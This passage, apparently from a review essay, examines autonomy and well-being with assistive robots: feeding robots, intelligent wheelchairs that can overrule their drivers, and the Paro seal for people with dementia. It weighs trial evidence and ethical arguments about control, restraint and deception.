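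The respondents were between 18 and 34, came from one university and only imagined using the robots. They may have underestimated the work of steering one, which Ruth would have to do at every meal. But the high score for a robot that users teach fits what happened in Ko's home. By changing the resting position, he set up a movement once and could then repeat it with one press. For someone who tires easily, such settings may preserve more control than constant steering.

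A feeling of control can also be misleading. In *Beyond Failure Recovery*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) worried that people become passive during a fully automated meal. Their program models the user's engagement as a number between 0 and 1 that gradually falls after each question from the robot. When the program predicts that engagement will fall too far below the level the user has chosen, the robot asks another question, unless that would tire the user too much. Some questions help the robot, such as where to insert the fork in a piece of food. Others, which the paper calls "fake", ask about the shape of the food, and the answer doesn't affect what the robot does.

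Ten young adults wore resistance bands to imitate limited mobility while the robot picked up food from a plate. Slightly more than half of its questions were fake. Participants were significantly more satisfied with how much control they felt they had with this robot than with one that asked only when it needed help, and nine of the ten preferred the robot that asked fake questions.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that users may think the fake questions affect the task, and that this raises concerns about deception. If Ruth believes her answers guide the fork, the questions are manipulative for the same reason as the robot's invented phone call to Arthur, because they work by giving her a false belief. The program could easily ask questions that do affect the meal instead, such as which food she wants next or whether she would like a rest. It can already ask useful questions partly to keep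 users engaged, so participants may have had more actual control as well as a stronger feeling of control. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of their satisfaction came from the fake questions.

### Nyam in a Barcelona hospital

*Relational Autonomy with Robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes a trial in which patients had very little actual control but were still delighted. The trial took place at a public hospital for geriatric and palliative care, where about half the patients need help with eating. Engineers made the robot, Nyam, by adding a camera, a screen and a speaker to a commercial feeding robot.

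Nine patients aged 52 to 86 each used the feeding robot for an afternoon snack on five consecutive days, for a total of 45 meals. Three patients used a version that they controlled with a button. Three used one that scooped when they looked at it and brought the spoon when they opened their mouths. The last three used a version that did the same and also greeted them and prompted them to keep eating.

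All nine participants could move their trunk and press a button. The hospital left out anyone with dementia, delirium or a low level of consciousness, and anyone in the last days of life. Participants also had to be highly cooperative, according to an earlier report by the engineers, Barrué, Suárez and colleagues (2024), in *NYAM*. The trial therefore provides no evidence about the patients who would find it hardest to refuse a spoonful.

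The robot delivered the food reliably, and nobody coughed, vomited or inhaled food. The three versions made no noticeable difference to the meals. In interviews, patients spoke very positively about their autonomy and well-being. However, they could not choose their snack, because custard ran off the spoon and rice pudding fell off it. The first patients got fat-free yoghurt, and later ones could also have ordinary yoghurt or a chocolate dessert. An engineer usually spent about 20 minutes adjusting the robot, and sometimes 45. The patient then needed at least ten minutes to eat between half and three quarters of a pot, and the spoon could not reach the rest.

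One patient, whom the study calls Miguel, had asked for custard but was given fat-free yoghurt. He lay in bed while seven people crowded into a small shared room to watch him eat it. He made everyone laugh by pulling faces at the eyes on the robot's screen. Afterwards a member of staff brought him his usual snack.

Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain the patients' enthusiasm through relational autonomy. They argue that the robot supported autonomy by fitting into the network of staff, relatives and equipment that already supported each patient. They call this capacity the robot's "heteronomy". The word usually means being subject to someone else's rule, but they follow the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas in using it for openness to others. The engineer and a nursing assistant adapted the robot to each patient's position and to the light in the room. The robot also prompted grandchildren to visit,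 relatives to make video calls to see it work, and a hospital director to come and greet a man who usually spent the day alone.

The interviews support the claim that this attention was good for patients. An 86-year-old woman said that she did not like the robot, then said that she had liked everything and wanted to continue "with all these people". An 83-year-old man was pleased that "they count on me to do things like this".

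They are much weaker evidence about autonomy. The woman wanted company and the man enjoyed being useful, but neither described a decision that the robot had let them make. Patients had no say over the food, the length of the set-up or the number of spectators. Relational theorists are right that a patient who depends on others needs their help to carry out any decision. Ko's carers helped him carry out his own decision when they moved his laptop out of the robot's way. In Barcelona, by contrast, the researchers had decided almost everything before they arrived.

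The trial also could not separate the effect of the robot from that of the visitors, because no patient had the same visitors without the robot or ate with the robot alone. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond well to being studied, and treat this as part of what a relational account should explain. But novelty wears off, and if the hospital used the robot every day so that staff could attend to other patients, patients might lose the company that made the trial a success. Three patients per version are also too few to show that the versions were equally good.

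Judging by the engineers' report, the talking robot seems to have sometimes worked against this company. It prompted patients in 57 of 261 spoonfuls, 39 of them with one patient. Barrué and colleagues describe the pauses that set off these prompts as distractions, usually caused by the television but also by visits from staff and conversations with relatives or roommates. Carers could set how long the robot waited before interrupting. A patient who stops eating to talk to her granddaughter has made a choice about the pace of her meal, and she should be able to turn off the prompts herself. Barrué and colleagues want future versions to recognise such conversations.

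### Control, independence or company

None of these studies followed users for months or compared how control, independence and company affect well-being. But for people who can and want to operate a robot, control seems to have contributed most to well-being. Ko gained only a little independence. An occupational therapist changed his rating at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", and he still relied on others for everything before the first bite. He valued the robot mainly because he could choose each bite, wait as long as he liked and change whatever annoyed him.

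His independence mattered partly because of its effect on other people. He said that with a plate beside him all day, he could take a bite, work for half an hour and take another without guilt, since nobody would be waiting to feed him. One carer did the laundry while he ate, and another time a carer had dinner with him.

Control over a meal can also make eating with others better. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to imagine an ideal robot for eating out. They conclude that the robot should put its user first, stay unobtrusive and adapt to the other people at the table. One participant said that when she goes to a restaurant with friends, she usually just has a drink and takes her food home. If a robot let her eat at her own pace without interrupting anyone, she could eat with them.

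The Barcelona patients, several of whom were very weak and had few visitors, probably benefited more from company than from control over the meal. A robot is an expensive and unreliable way to provide company, and a hospital that wants to offer it at meals could start by sending someone to sit with patients.

Some people also do not want to control their meals. A 74-year-old man in the Barcelona trial said that he was perfectly calm when others fed him, and that he cared whether the person feeding him felt comfortable. Ko expected to keep letting carers feed him when he was in a hurry or wanted ramen, which his robot could not pick up. Both men still need a carer to be available at mealtimes, so a care home that buys feeding robots should not count on cutting carers' mealtime hours.

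## A powered wheelchair that can overrule its driver

An intelligent wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with sensors and a computer that can change the driver's command before it reaches the motors. It can prevent collisions and falls by sometimes not going where the driver steers. A misjudgment by the chair can be more serious than one by a feeding robot, because it may leave the driver unable to leave the room, while the feeding robot's user gets a bite at the wrong moment.

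### Stopping, slowing and steering

Suppose Joan, an 82-year-old care home resident, is driving towards a downward step that she has not noticed. The chair could stop and block any further movement in that direction, slow down to give her time to see the step, or steer around it while she keeps pushing the joystick forward. A milder option is only to warn her. The Health Research Authority's *An Assistive Powered Wheelchair* describes a British trial of such an obstacle alert.

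Many chairs combine these methods. LUCI, a commercial accessory for powered wheelchairs, divides the chair's surroundings into eight zones and updates the speed limit for each zone ten times a second. As Joan nears the step, the limit ahead of her drops, but she can still turn away. Loke, Goh and colleagues, in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, added a steering program called REACT. When LUCI would slow the driver substantially, REACT scores 21 directions within 60 degrees of the driver's own for safety and closeness to the driver's command, then chooses the best.

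A wheelchair has to start braking early to stop comfortably. In *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, 20 able-bodied people in their twenties preferred an automated wheelchair that travelled at about 5 km/h and braked at 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second squared. At 5 km/h and 0.5 metres per second squared, a chair needs almost two metres to stop (*v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is speed and *d* is deceleration). The chair would therefore have to overrule Joan while she still had time to notice the step and turn by herself.

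### Blending two commands

Engineers use the term shared control for an arrangement that combines the user's command and the robot's own plan into one movement. The simplest version is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *a*) × user command + *a* × robot command

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors and *a* is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the user has full control) to 1 (the robot does). Suppose Joan is driving straight ahead at half a metre per second, and the step runs across her path two metres away. The computer would keep the same speed but turn left at 40 degrees a second. The results below treat the chair as a single point.

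| Robot's share (*a*) | Rate of turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10° a second | Curves too gently and goes over the step after about 4.4 seconds |
| 0.5 | 20° a second | Turns in time, coming within about 60 cm of the step |
| 1 | 40° a second | Turns sharply, and the joystick has no effect |

The middle setting fails if Joan sees the step and turns right at 40 degrees a second. Her turn and the computer's cancel out, and the chair goes straight over the edge, although either command alone would have been safe. Loke and colleagues avoid averaging for a related reason. Blending commands can make the chair behave unpredictably when the computer's estimate of the driver's intent is uncertain. REACT passes the driver's command through unchanged unless it is unsafe.

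A fixed share would also interfere with Joan all day, even in an empty corridor. Designers can make *a* depend on the danger instead, but *a* may have to reach 1 close to the edge to keep her safe. Blending can therefore make the chair's interventions smoother, but someone still has to decide whether the chair may overrule her.

Another approach, used in *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to give the driver more influence over the planned path the more often she uses the joystick. This lets her insist without finding a button. But a hand tremor could look like insistence, and a driver who tires easily would have less influence.

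### People who are refused a powered wheelchair

Joan might not be allowed a powered wheelchair at all. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) estimates that about 65% of older people in Canadian institutions have a cognitive impairment. Many institutions ban powered wheelchairs because they fear collisions, and others require a driving assessment. A resident who fails it and cannot push a manual chair has to wait for someone to move her. *Wheelchair as a nexus* quotes a stroke survivor in a Chinese nursing home who worried about losing control of an electric wheelchair but found it troublesome to need a caregiver every time he used a manual one.

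A chair that restricts Joan's movements could therefore make her more independent. She might be unable to drive into a wall, but she could decide where to spend her day without asking anyone, such as by going to lunch early or visiting a friend.

This argument depends on what would happen without the intelligent chair. If Joan already drives an ordinary one, she gains no new mobility in exchange for the restrictions, though she may have fewer accidents. If the home refused her an ordinary chair, that refusal may have been wrong. Once a home owns intelligent chairs, it may find it easier to impose them on everyone than to assess each driver fairly.

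There is little direct evidence that such chairs let people do more. How and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which six older people with mild dementia tried a chair that stopped when its padded skirt touched something. One became more mobile and felt better. Another disliked the chair's slowness and bulk, and other participants were unsuitable for longer use.

The wheelchair developed by How and colleagues used a camera to detect obstacles, stopped before hitting them and then suggested a direction aloud. They recruited five residents with cognitive impairment, but only two completed the study. Each drove an obstacle course five times with the system and five times without it. Both had fewer collisions with the system and found driving less demanding. One made all ten right turns without a collision when using the system, compared with one in ten without it. But neither finished the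 course faster with the system, and the other participant followed only 56% of the spoken suggestions. The camera faced forward, so the system could not prevent collisions at the sides or back.

### Which kind of help residents preferred

In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) asked ten care-home residents what kind of control they wanted. The residents were aged 62 to 98, had mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and lived in three homes in British Columbia. Seven used manual wheelchairs, and five of these had been refused a powered one.

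The chair only appeared to be intelligent. A researcher nearby held a second joystick and could override the resident's commands, which let the team test forms of help that would have been hard to build. The researchers explained this beforehand, but some residents seemed to think the chair was acting by itself. They tried three modes:

- **Stopping:** the chair slowed within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped within 30 cm.
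- **Steering:** the chair turned away from an obstacle, usually without slowing down.
- **Automatic:** the chair did all the driving, but the resident could stop it.

Over five days, each resident used every mode three times in each of five tasks: using an elevator, parking at a table, backing into a space, driving along a hallway and getting through an obstacle course. They then ranked the modes for each task, so the ten residents produced 50 rankings of each pair of modes.

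| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

The preferences for steering were statistically significant overall, but no result was significant within any single task. Each person also supplied five of the 50 rankings in every comparison, so a few people with firm views could have strongly influenced the totals.

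Residents' comments help explain the pattern. The chair kept them moving when it steered, but when it stopped they had to find their own way round the obstacle, and one resident complained that "it takes hours to get in here". How and colleagues report a similar result from another chair. Some people could not finish a household course when the chair only prevented collisions, but all of them finished when it shared the steering. However, more cognitively able drivers may have resisted the chair's corrections.

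Most residents seemed willing to give up some control over the route but not the destination. One man was frustrated when the chair's voice directed him somewhere he did not want to go. A woman wanted it to follow her choice "even if it was the wrong thing", provided it hurt nobody. Similarly, Formosa's imagined robot chose its own way across the room, but Sally decided that she wanted tea. A chair that steers Joan round a table helps her reach lunch, while one that takes her back to her bedroom overrides her decision to go.

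Preferences also changed with the task and the person's condition. In the hallway, five residents preferred automatic driving and two preferred steering. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted automatic driving when he had trouble moving, but otherwise wanted to steer himself. Another resident often fell asleep in automatic mode and feared she would forget how to drive. These are good reasons to let a driver switch modes during the day.

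The human operator made almost no mistakes, and the researchers never offered the residents an ordinary powered chair, because it would have been unsafe for some of them. The rankings therefore show which kind of help the residents preferred when it worked, but not whether they would have preferred no help.

### Trials of working chairs

Real sensors make more mistakes. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) tested a device that slows a chair and steers it round obstacles, with 23 regular drivers who had neurological conditions but no cognitive disorder. On the hardest of three courses, 61% of drivers had a collision without the device and 39% had one with it. The average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65, and the course took about five seconds longer. But five drivers had more collisions with the device than without it. This may have been chance, since each had only a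 few collisions, but an average improvement does not show that the device helps a particular driver. The device also could not detect holes or kerbs, so it would have missed Joan's step.

Xu and colleagues compared manual driving, full automation and shared control with 21 people without impairments. In a corridor full of obstacles, the chair had 27 collisions under manual control, 158 when it drove itself and 18 under shared control. The difference between manual and shared control was not statistically significant, and everyone used shared control last, after practising with the other two. The 158 collisions are the more useful result, because when the computer is wrong, a driver who can overrule it protects her safety as well as her autonomy.

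Loke and colleagues ran longer trials with four people who use powered wheelchairs every day. Three completed the driving sessions in a busy hospital, where they drove without help, with LUCI's speed limits, and with LUCI and REACT together. The researchers counted collisions, dangerous drop-offs and emergency stops by staff.

| Driver | No help | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 65 with motor neurone disease, using a joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
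| Man of 64 with a spinal cord injury, steering by breath | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Man of 29 with cerebral palsy and impaired vision, using a joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The third man rated his comfort at 2 or 3 out of 7 without help and 6 or 7 with REACT. Yet he expected that in his own surroundings he would do the tasks less often with REACT than without it, and he preferred REACT on a gentler setting. Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected turns disoriented him because he could not see well.

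He and the fourth driver also chose to try a van ramp, which their caregivers normally handle for them. Both said they felt confident enough to try it only with the chair's help. This supports the idea that restricting some movements can make others possible, though a supervised test on one ramp doesn't show that the drivers would do more at home.

### Performance and the sense of agency

A sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. It differs from autonomy, because someone can feel in charge of a decision that others have arranged, or feel little control over a machine they chose freely. It still matters here, because a driver who constantly feels that the chair is controlling her movement may stop using it.

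Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how the robot's share of control affects this feeling. They applied the blending rule to a robotic arm instead of a wheelchair. Twenty-four people from the general population used a joystick to guide the arm to a small can, while the computer pulled the arm straight toward it with *a* set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants did not know the setting when they rated four statements, including one that the arm had moved as if it was "obeying my will".

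As the robot's share of control rose, the arm took a shorter path but participants felt less agency. Participants tended to feel more agency when the arm took a longer path, with a correlation of 0.52 between path length and sense of agency. In some trials with a high robot share, however, the arm took a nearly direct path and the agency score was still above neutral.

Even at *a* = 1, the arm moved only while the participant used the joystick, which also set its speed. Participants had lost control of the direction but could still stop the arm by letting go. The driver of Leblong's wheelchair can stop it the same way. This is a valuable protection against being taken somewhere unwillingly, but it does not help when the chair stops the driver from going forward.

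In the second part of the study, participants used a dial to set the robot's share of control while picking up a bottle or a golf ball. The average setting was about 0.5 in more than half of the 192 trials. In 20% of trials it was around 1, and in fewer than 5% it was 0. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't change it after the task began. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced participants and that using the dial during the task may have been too demanding. If wheelchair drivers behave the same way, whoever chooses the default setting will often decide how much control drivers have.

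Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently. They cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which a robotic arm took less effort to use in automatic mode, but those who steered it manually were more satisfied. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) cites another study, in which people felt less in control of a robot in automatic mode and felt less stressed after switching to manual.

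Collier and colleagues propose monitoring the feeling during use by measuring the angle between the user's command and the robot's actual movement. Loke and colleagues measured a similar disagreement in their wheelchairs and found that it rose when the chair helped, although drivers often welcomed the help. Joan may feel that a small turn away from a door frame serves her intention, because she wants to reach the dining room. If a designer only minimised disagreement, the chair would also have to let her drive over the step.

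### A restraint or a brake

Care regulators generally count a device as a physical restraint if it limits a person's movement and the person cannot easily remove it. A belt that fastens behind a wheelchair is a standard example. A chair that holds Joan in front of a step seems to fit this description while she wants to go forward. But a car's automatic brake also overrules its driver, and few people would call it a restraint. It acts when a crash is close, releases control within seconds, and in many cars can be overridden by steering or accelerating firmly.

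The severity of the likely harm explains part of the difference. Going over a step could tip the chair and break Joan's hip, while brushing a door frame would scratch some paint. One resident in Viswanathan and colleagues' study wanted the chair to be less cautious, and a chair that keeps well away from everything also stops its driver from getting close to tables, shelves and friends. Overriding Joan at a door frame therefore requires a much stronger justification than overriding her at a step.

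It also matters who would get hurt. Leblong and colleagues cite research in which 7.6% of the people affected by wheelchair accidents were bystanders hit by the chair. Stopping Joan before she hits another resident protects that resident, so it isn't paternalism. A designer could reasonably let her override the chair at a step but not when someone is standing in front of her. The chair would then have to distinguish people from furniture, which it can't do with a sensor that measures only distance.

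A brief, reversible stop is easier to justify than a lasting one. Joan can usually turn away from the step and go elsewhere, whereas a belt holds her in place. But if she is boxed in at a crowded table, the chair may block every direction until a carer arrives, restraining her much as the belt would. A software boundary could restrict her even more. The steering mode in Viswanathan and colleagues' study also slowed or stopped residents who left the test area. That was sensible in an experiment, but the same function could confine a resident to one corridor for months without anyone locking a door.

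When a wheelchair can overrule its driver, letting the driver override it makes the biggest difference. LUCI's driver can suspend its limits with one button, and Loke and colleagues let each driver choose a control that either switched REACT on and off or paused it for 30 seconds. An override is of little use to a driver who cannot press it, and the team also connected these controls to switches that people with different impairments could reach.

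Joan's chair could use its override to treat her as Mill would treat the man at the damaged bridge. It would stop, tell her there is a step down ahead, and let her continue if she confirmed that she knew and still wanted to go. Soft paternalism supports that first stop because she may not have seen the step. It also supports a longer stop and a call to a carer if she cannot understand the danger at that moment, though a diagnosis in her file would not settle whether she can.

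Who sets the limits also matters. INSA Rennes' *Smart power wheelchair* describes a chair whose driver selects an "assistance mode" on the normal controls, after someone has adjusted it to the driver's needs. If Joan and her therapist choose the settings together and review them after a few weeks, she has agreed to the chair's stop much as she agreed to the brake in a car she bought. If the home imposes the settings as a condition of having any chair, her agreement is much weaker. She may still be better off than she was in bed, but the home should not treat her acceptance as proof that she wants every restriction.

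### What the safety rules cover

The international standard ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for robots that work close to people. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including some that carry people. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, remove them by design where possible, guard against the rest and warn users about what remains. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the second edition is a final draft in the approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition. The draft covers physical contact between people and robots and functional safety, the reliability of the systems that prevent accidents.

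The new edition will probably not apply to Joan's chair. ISO does not intend it for medical applications, and Leblong and colleagues' wheelchair was a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class in European law. According to the German abstract of an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the document also contains no requirements for transporting people.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks to health and safety, including psychological stress from interacting with a machine. European law regulates wheelchairs mainly as medical devices, but machinery requirements can apply where they are more specific than the medical device rules. The Regulation also requires some machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate what they are about to do and why. Such an explanation would help Joan at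 the step, but the requirement might not cover a chair that follows fixed rules, as REACT does.

Neither the standard nor the Regulation gives Joan a general right to set the chair's limits or override them. Both address harm, so they give a manufacturer good reason not to build a chair that stops her halfway across a road, but much less reason to avoid building one that keeps her out of the garden.

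## A robot seal for people with dementia

The care-home residents who tried intelligent wheelchairs had cognitive impairments, but most could still say where they wanted to go. Many people who use Paro, a robot seal, can no longer explain what they want, and some believe the seal is alive. Carers have to decide whether comfort that depends on that mistaken belief is good for these people, and how to respect their decisions when they can make few of them.

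### What Paro does

The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata modelled Paro on a baby harp seal. It is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, about as much as a small newborn. Its sensors respond to touch, light, sound, temperature and how someone holds it. It cannot crawl, but it moves its head and flippers, blinks and makes seal noises. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, add that Paro learns the name its users give it and gradually makes more affectionate sounds and gestures.

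Care homes mostly use Paro where live animals would be impractical. Most Australian homes do not let residents keep pets, according to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026). Staff put the seal on one resident's lap, or on a table for a group. In a New Zealand trial, residents talked to and touched Paro more than the home's dog, and more of them joined conversations about the robot (*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, 2013). *A Seal That Heals* (Ohno, Zeid and Hung, 2025) reports that Paro delighted ten Canadian residents with dementia who used it in group sessions.

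### The Australian trial

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial, with 415 people in 28 care homes in Queensland. Most had severe dementia, scoring on average about 7 out of 30 on a test of cognition. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes to three groups so that residents would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, each participant had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten, participants had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the other nine continued their usual care.

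A research assistant gave the resident the seal with a fixed introduction, then left them alone with it. In earlier trials someone had usually led the session, which made it hard to separate the robot's effect from that of human company.

The researchers filmed participants before and during a session and timed each kind of behaviour. The table gives the statistically significant differences after ten weeks as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

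| Outcome | Paro against the switched-off seal | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 0.61 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| More talking | 0.29 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| More visible pleasure | Not significant | 0.20 | Not significant |
| Less time with a neutral expression | Not significant | 0.18 | 0.20 |
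| Less agitation on film | Not significant | 0.12 | Not significant |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Paro held residents' attention better than the switched-off seal, but switching it on made no clear difference to their mood or agitation. Only Paro gave significantly more pleasure than usual care, but the direct comparison between the two seals does not show that Paro gave more pleasure than the switched-off one, although a modest advantage remains possible. In the first week Paro produced clearly more pleasure than the switched-off seal (*d* = 0.59), but by the fifth week the gap was no longer significant, so some of Paro's appeal was probably novelty.

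In the first and fifth weeks, residents with Paro also showed more anger than those receiving usual care. In the recordings, a few residents got angry because the session had interrupted them, because other residents kept handling the seal, or because the assistant took it away. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the benefits had disappeared.

Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be a good option when money is short. The toy in their study was itself a real Paro, with the same weight and fur, so a cheap one might not work as well.

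### Newer trials

Later reviews disagree about whether such robots reduce agitation. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, pooled four trials and found a significant reduction of 0.36 standard deviations. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, also pooled four trials, all using Paro, and found a reduction of 0.32, which was not significant. The estimates are nearly the same size, and both pools include the Australian participants and a group from Norway. Kim and Jeon's method allows for more uncertainty when there are few trials, and their range extends from a slight worsening to a substantial benefit (−0.07 to 0.71).

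Two reviews rate the evidence on agitation as very uncertain and do not find that the trials justify routine use of care robots. Neither review found a significant improvement in quality of life. In one American trial, a table seems to show that anxiety and depression rose with Paro, but the conclusion reports that anxiety fell. Only one of the four Paro trials in *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment* found an improvement in sleep at night.

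Inoue and colleagues tested Paro in six Japanese group homes, where staff put it on a common-room table for an hour either once or three times a week. After a month, the burden that carers reported had fallen significantly more with three weekly sessions than with one, but residents' symptoms had not. The study had no group without Paro, the pandemic stopped it early, and the carers who rated the burden knew how often Paro was used. Shibata also co-authored the study.

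Studies disagree about who benefits most. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more, but Kim and Jeon cite the Norwegian trial, in which quality of life improved only among people with severe dementia. A home therefore cannot tell from a resident's file whether she will like Paro, and staff have to offer it and watch how she responds.

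### Comfort that rests on a false belief

Suppose Vera, who is 88 and has advanced dementia, strokes Paro every afternoon. She calls it Bess, after a dog she once owned, and believes Bess is pleased to see her.

Sparrow and Sparrow (*In The Hands Of Machines*, 2006) argue that giving people robots as companions is unethical because it is "akin to deception". The supposed benefits, they write, depend on people taking robots for something they are not. Unlike a robot, which anyone can switch off, a friend or a pet has its own needs and makes inconvenient demands. On their view, Vera values Bess's affection, but Bess has none, so Vera is not getting what comforts her.

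Robert Sparrow had gone further in *The march of the robot dogs* (2002), arguing that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately and that robot pets encourage them to violate it. This duty is hard to apply to Vera, who cannot help her mistake, so any blame would have to fall on the people who designed Paro or gave it to her.

The Australian results cast some doubt on the claim that the comfort comes from a false belief. Residents showed about as much pleasure with a seal that never moved as with one that did. They may have taken the still seal for an animal too, or a soft, heavy object may be pleasant to hold whatever one believes about it. Moyle and colleagues did not measure what residents believed, so we cannot tell from the trial which explanation is right.

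Amanda and Noel Sharkey list deception and infantilisation among six concerns about robot care in *Granny and the robots* (2012). Infantilisation, or treating an adult as a child, can happen without deception. A resident may know that Paro is a machine and still feel humiliated when a carer hands her a cuddly toy and talks to her as if she were a small child. Much depends on how staff present the seal. In the Japanese homes they announced, "Please play with PARO", which some adults would find childish. Asking "Would you like to see this robot?" leaves a resident free to be curious, amused or uninterested.

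Researchers disagree about whether Paro deceives anyone. Sorell and Draper argue that it does not, because deception requires an intention to make someone believe something false. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) reply that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create a harmful illusion of feeling or thought even if nobody intends it. The disagreement is partly about what "deception" means. Whether the staff intend to mislead Vera affects how much they are to blame, but she has the same false belief either way. A nurse who tells her that Bess has missed her all morning is lying by any definition.

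Staff face a harder choice when Vera forms the belief on her own. Redmalm and colleagues point out in *Robot Dilemmas* that correcting her can seem to question her competence and defeats the robot's purpose, while lying can also damage the relationship. A workable rule is to introduce Paro as a robot, answer truthfully if she sincerely asks whether it is alive, and not argue if she calls it Bess.

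### Playing along, and asking older people

One reply to the critics is that many users are knowingly pretending. Adults cry at films and talk to photographs of the dead without believing that anyone can hear them. A resident who knows what Paro is can enjoy it in the same way, and calling her deceived would insult her. This is a good answer for people with mild dementia, but it does not cover Vera, because she cannot stop and say what is real, as someone who is pretending can.

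Another reply is that comfort matters, particularly when the alternatives are poor. Before their sessions, the Australian residents were mostly sitting, wandering aimlessly, lying down or asleep. Doctors often treat agitation with drugs that can have serious side effects. A few minutes of pleasure with a seal compares well with either, even if the effect is small and brief.

Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans (2019), in *The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged-Care Settings*, object that the Sparrows tell older people what is good for them without considering what they want. The objection is awkward for the Sparrows, who themselves criticise experts for ignoring older people's opinions. But Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues also report that older people, when asked, have reservations about the robots. They fear dehumanised care, worry about autonomy and privacy, and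 regard robots as a "necessary evil" in an underfunded system. They also tend to imagine that the users are lonelier or more confused than themselves, so asking healthy 75-year-olds is a poor substitute for finding out how Vera responds.

### How theories of well-being judge Vera's comfort

For a hedonist, Vera's pleasure counts in full whether or not Bess exists, and so does any distress the mistake causes. AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’* quotes the researcher Wei Qi Koh as saying that some people thought their robotic pets had died when the batteries ran out. A hedonist should therefore want staff to keep the robot charged and watch for residents who grieve over it.

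On a desire theory, whether the seal benefits Vera depends on what she wants. It fulfils a desire for something soft to stroke, but not a desire to be with a living dog, however contented she feels. Asking what she would want if she knew all the facts does not help much, because if she could understand them, she would no longer have advanced dementia and might not need the seal.

On an objective list that includes knowledge and friendship, the false belief counts against Paro. But pleasure is on most lists too, and Vera loses no friendship by holding a seal during an hour when nobody would have visited. The objection becomes much stronger if the home uses Paro to save staff time, which Moyle and colleagues warn against. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this could start. While the project was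 running in a Canadian home, someone always accompanied residents, but when the researchers returned to collect Paro, they found that staff had been leaving it with residents unsupervised.

All three theories are therefore compatible with offering Paro as an extra to someone who enjoys it. But if the choice were between an hour of delight with the seal and a duller hour with a volunteer, a hedonist would have to favour the seal, while the Sparrows would not.

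### Earlier values against present interests

Vera taught biology for thirty years. In her sixties she saw a television report about robot pets and told her daughter that giving one to an old woman was an insult and that nobody must ever do it to her. Her daughter now finds her rocking Paro in her arms and asks the care home to take it away.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best argument for the daughter in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole. For instance, someone may care about being honest even when dishonesty would be more pleasant. Dworkin held that critical interests survive after a person forgets them. He also thought that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone with advanced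 dementia can no longer do this, so in his view her present wishes lack the authority of an autonomous decision. Her earlier decision still stands because she has been unable to replace it.

Dworkin applied this to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who turned the pages of her mystery novels at random but seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He thought doctors who treated her anyway would violate her autonomy, though he allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her.

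The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should attend to Margo as she is now. People who sign such documents cannot know what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can no longer revise their instructions. Dresser also doubted that most people plan their lives around the values Dworkin described, since many take each day as it comes and care a good deal about comfort. And if dementia destroys most of what connects Margo to her earlier self, it is unclear why that self should decide for her.

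The last argument depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, points out that definitions based on memory and self-awareness leave out the body, culture and relationships. Vera's daughter, who visits every week, has no doubt that Vera is still the same person. Even if her daughter is right, Dresser's other arguments still hold.

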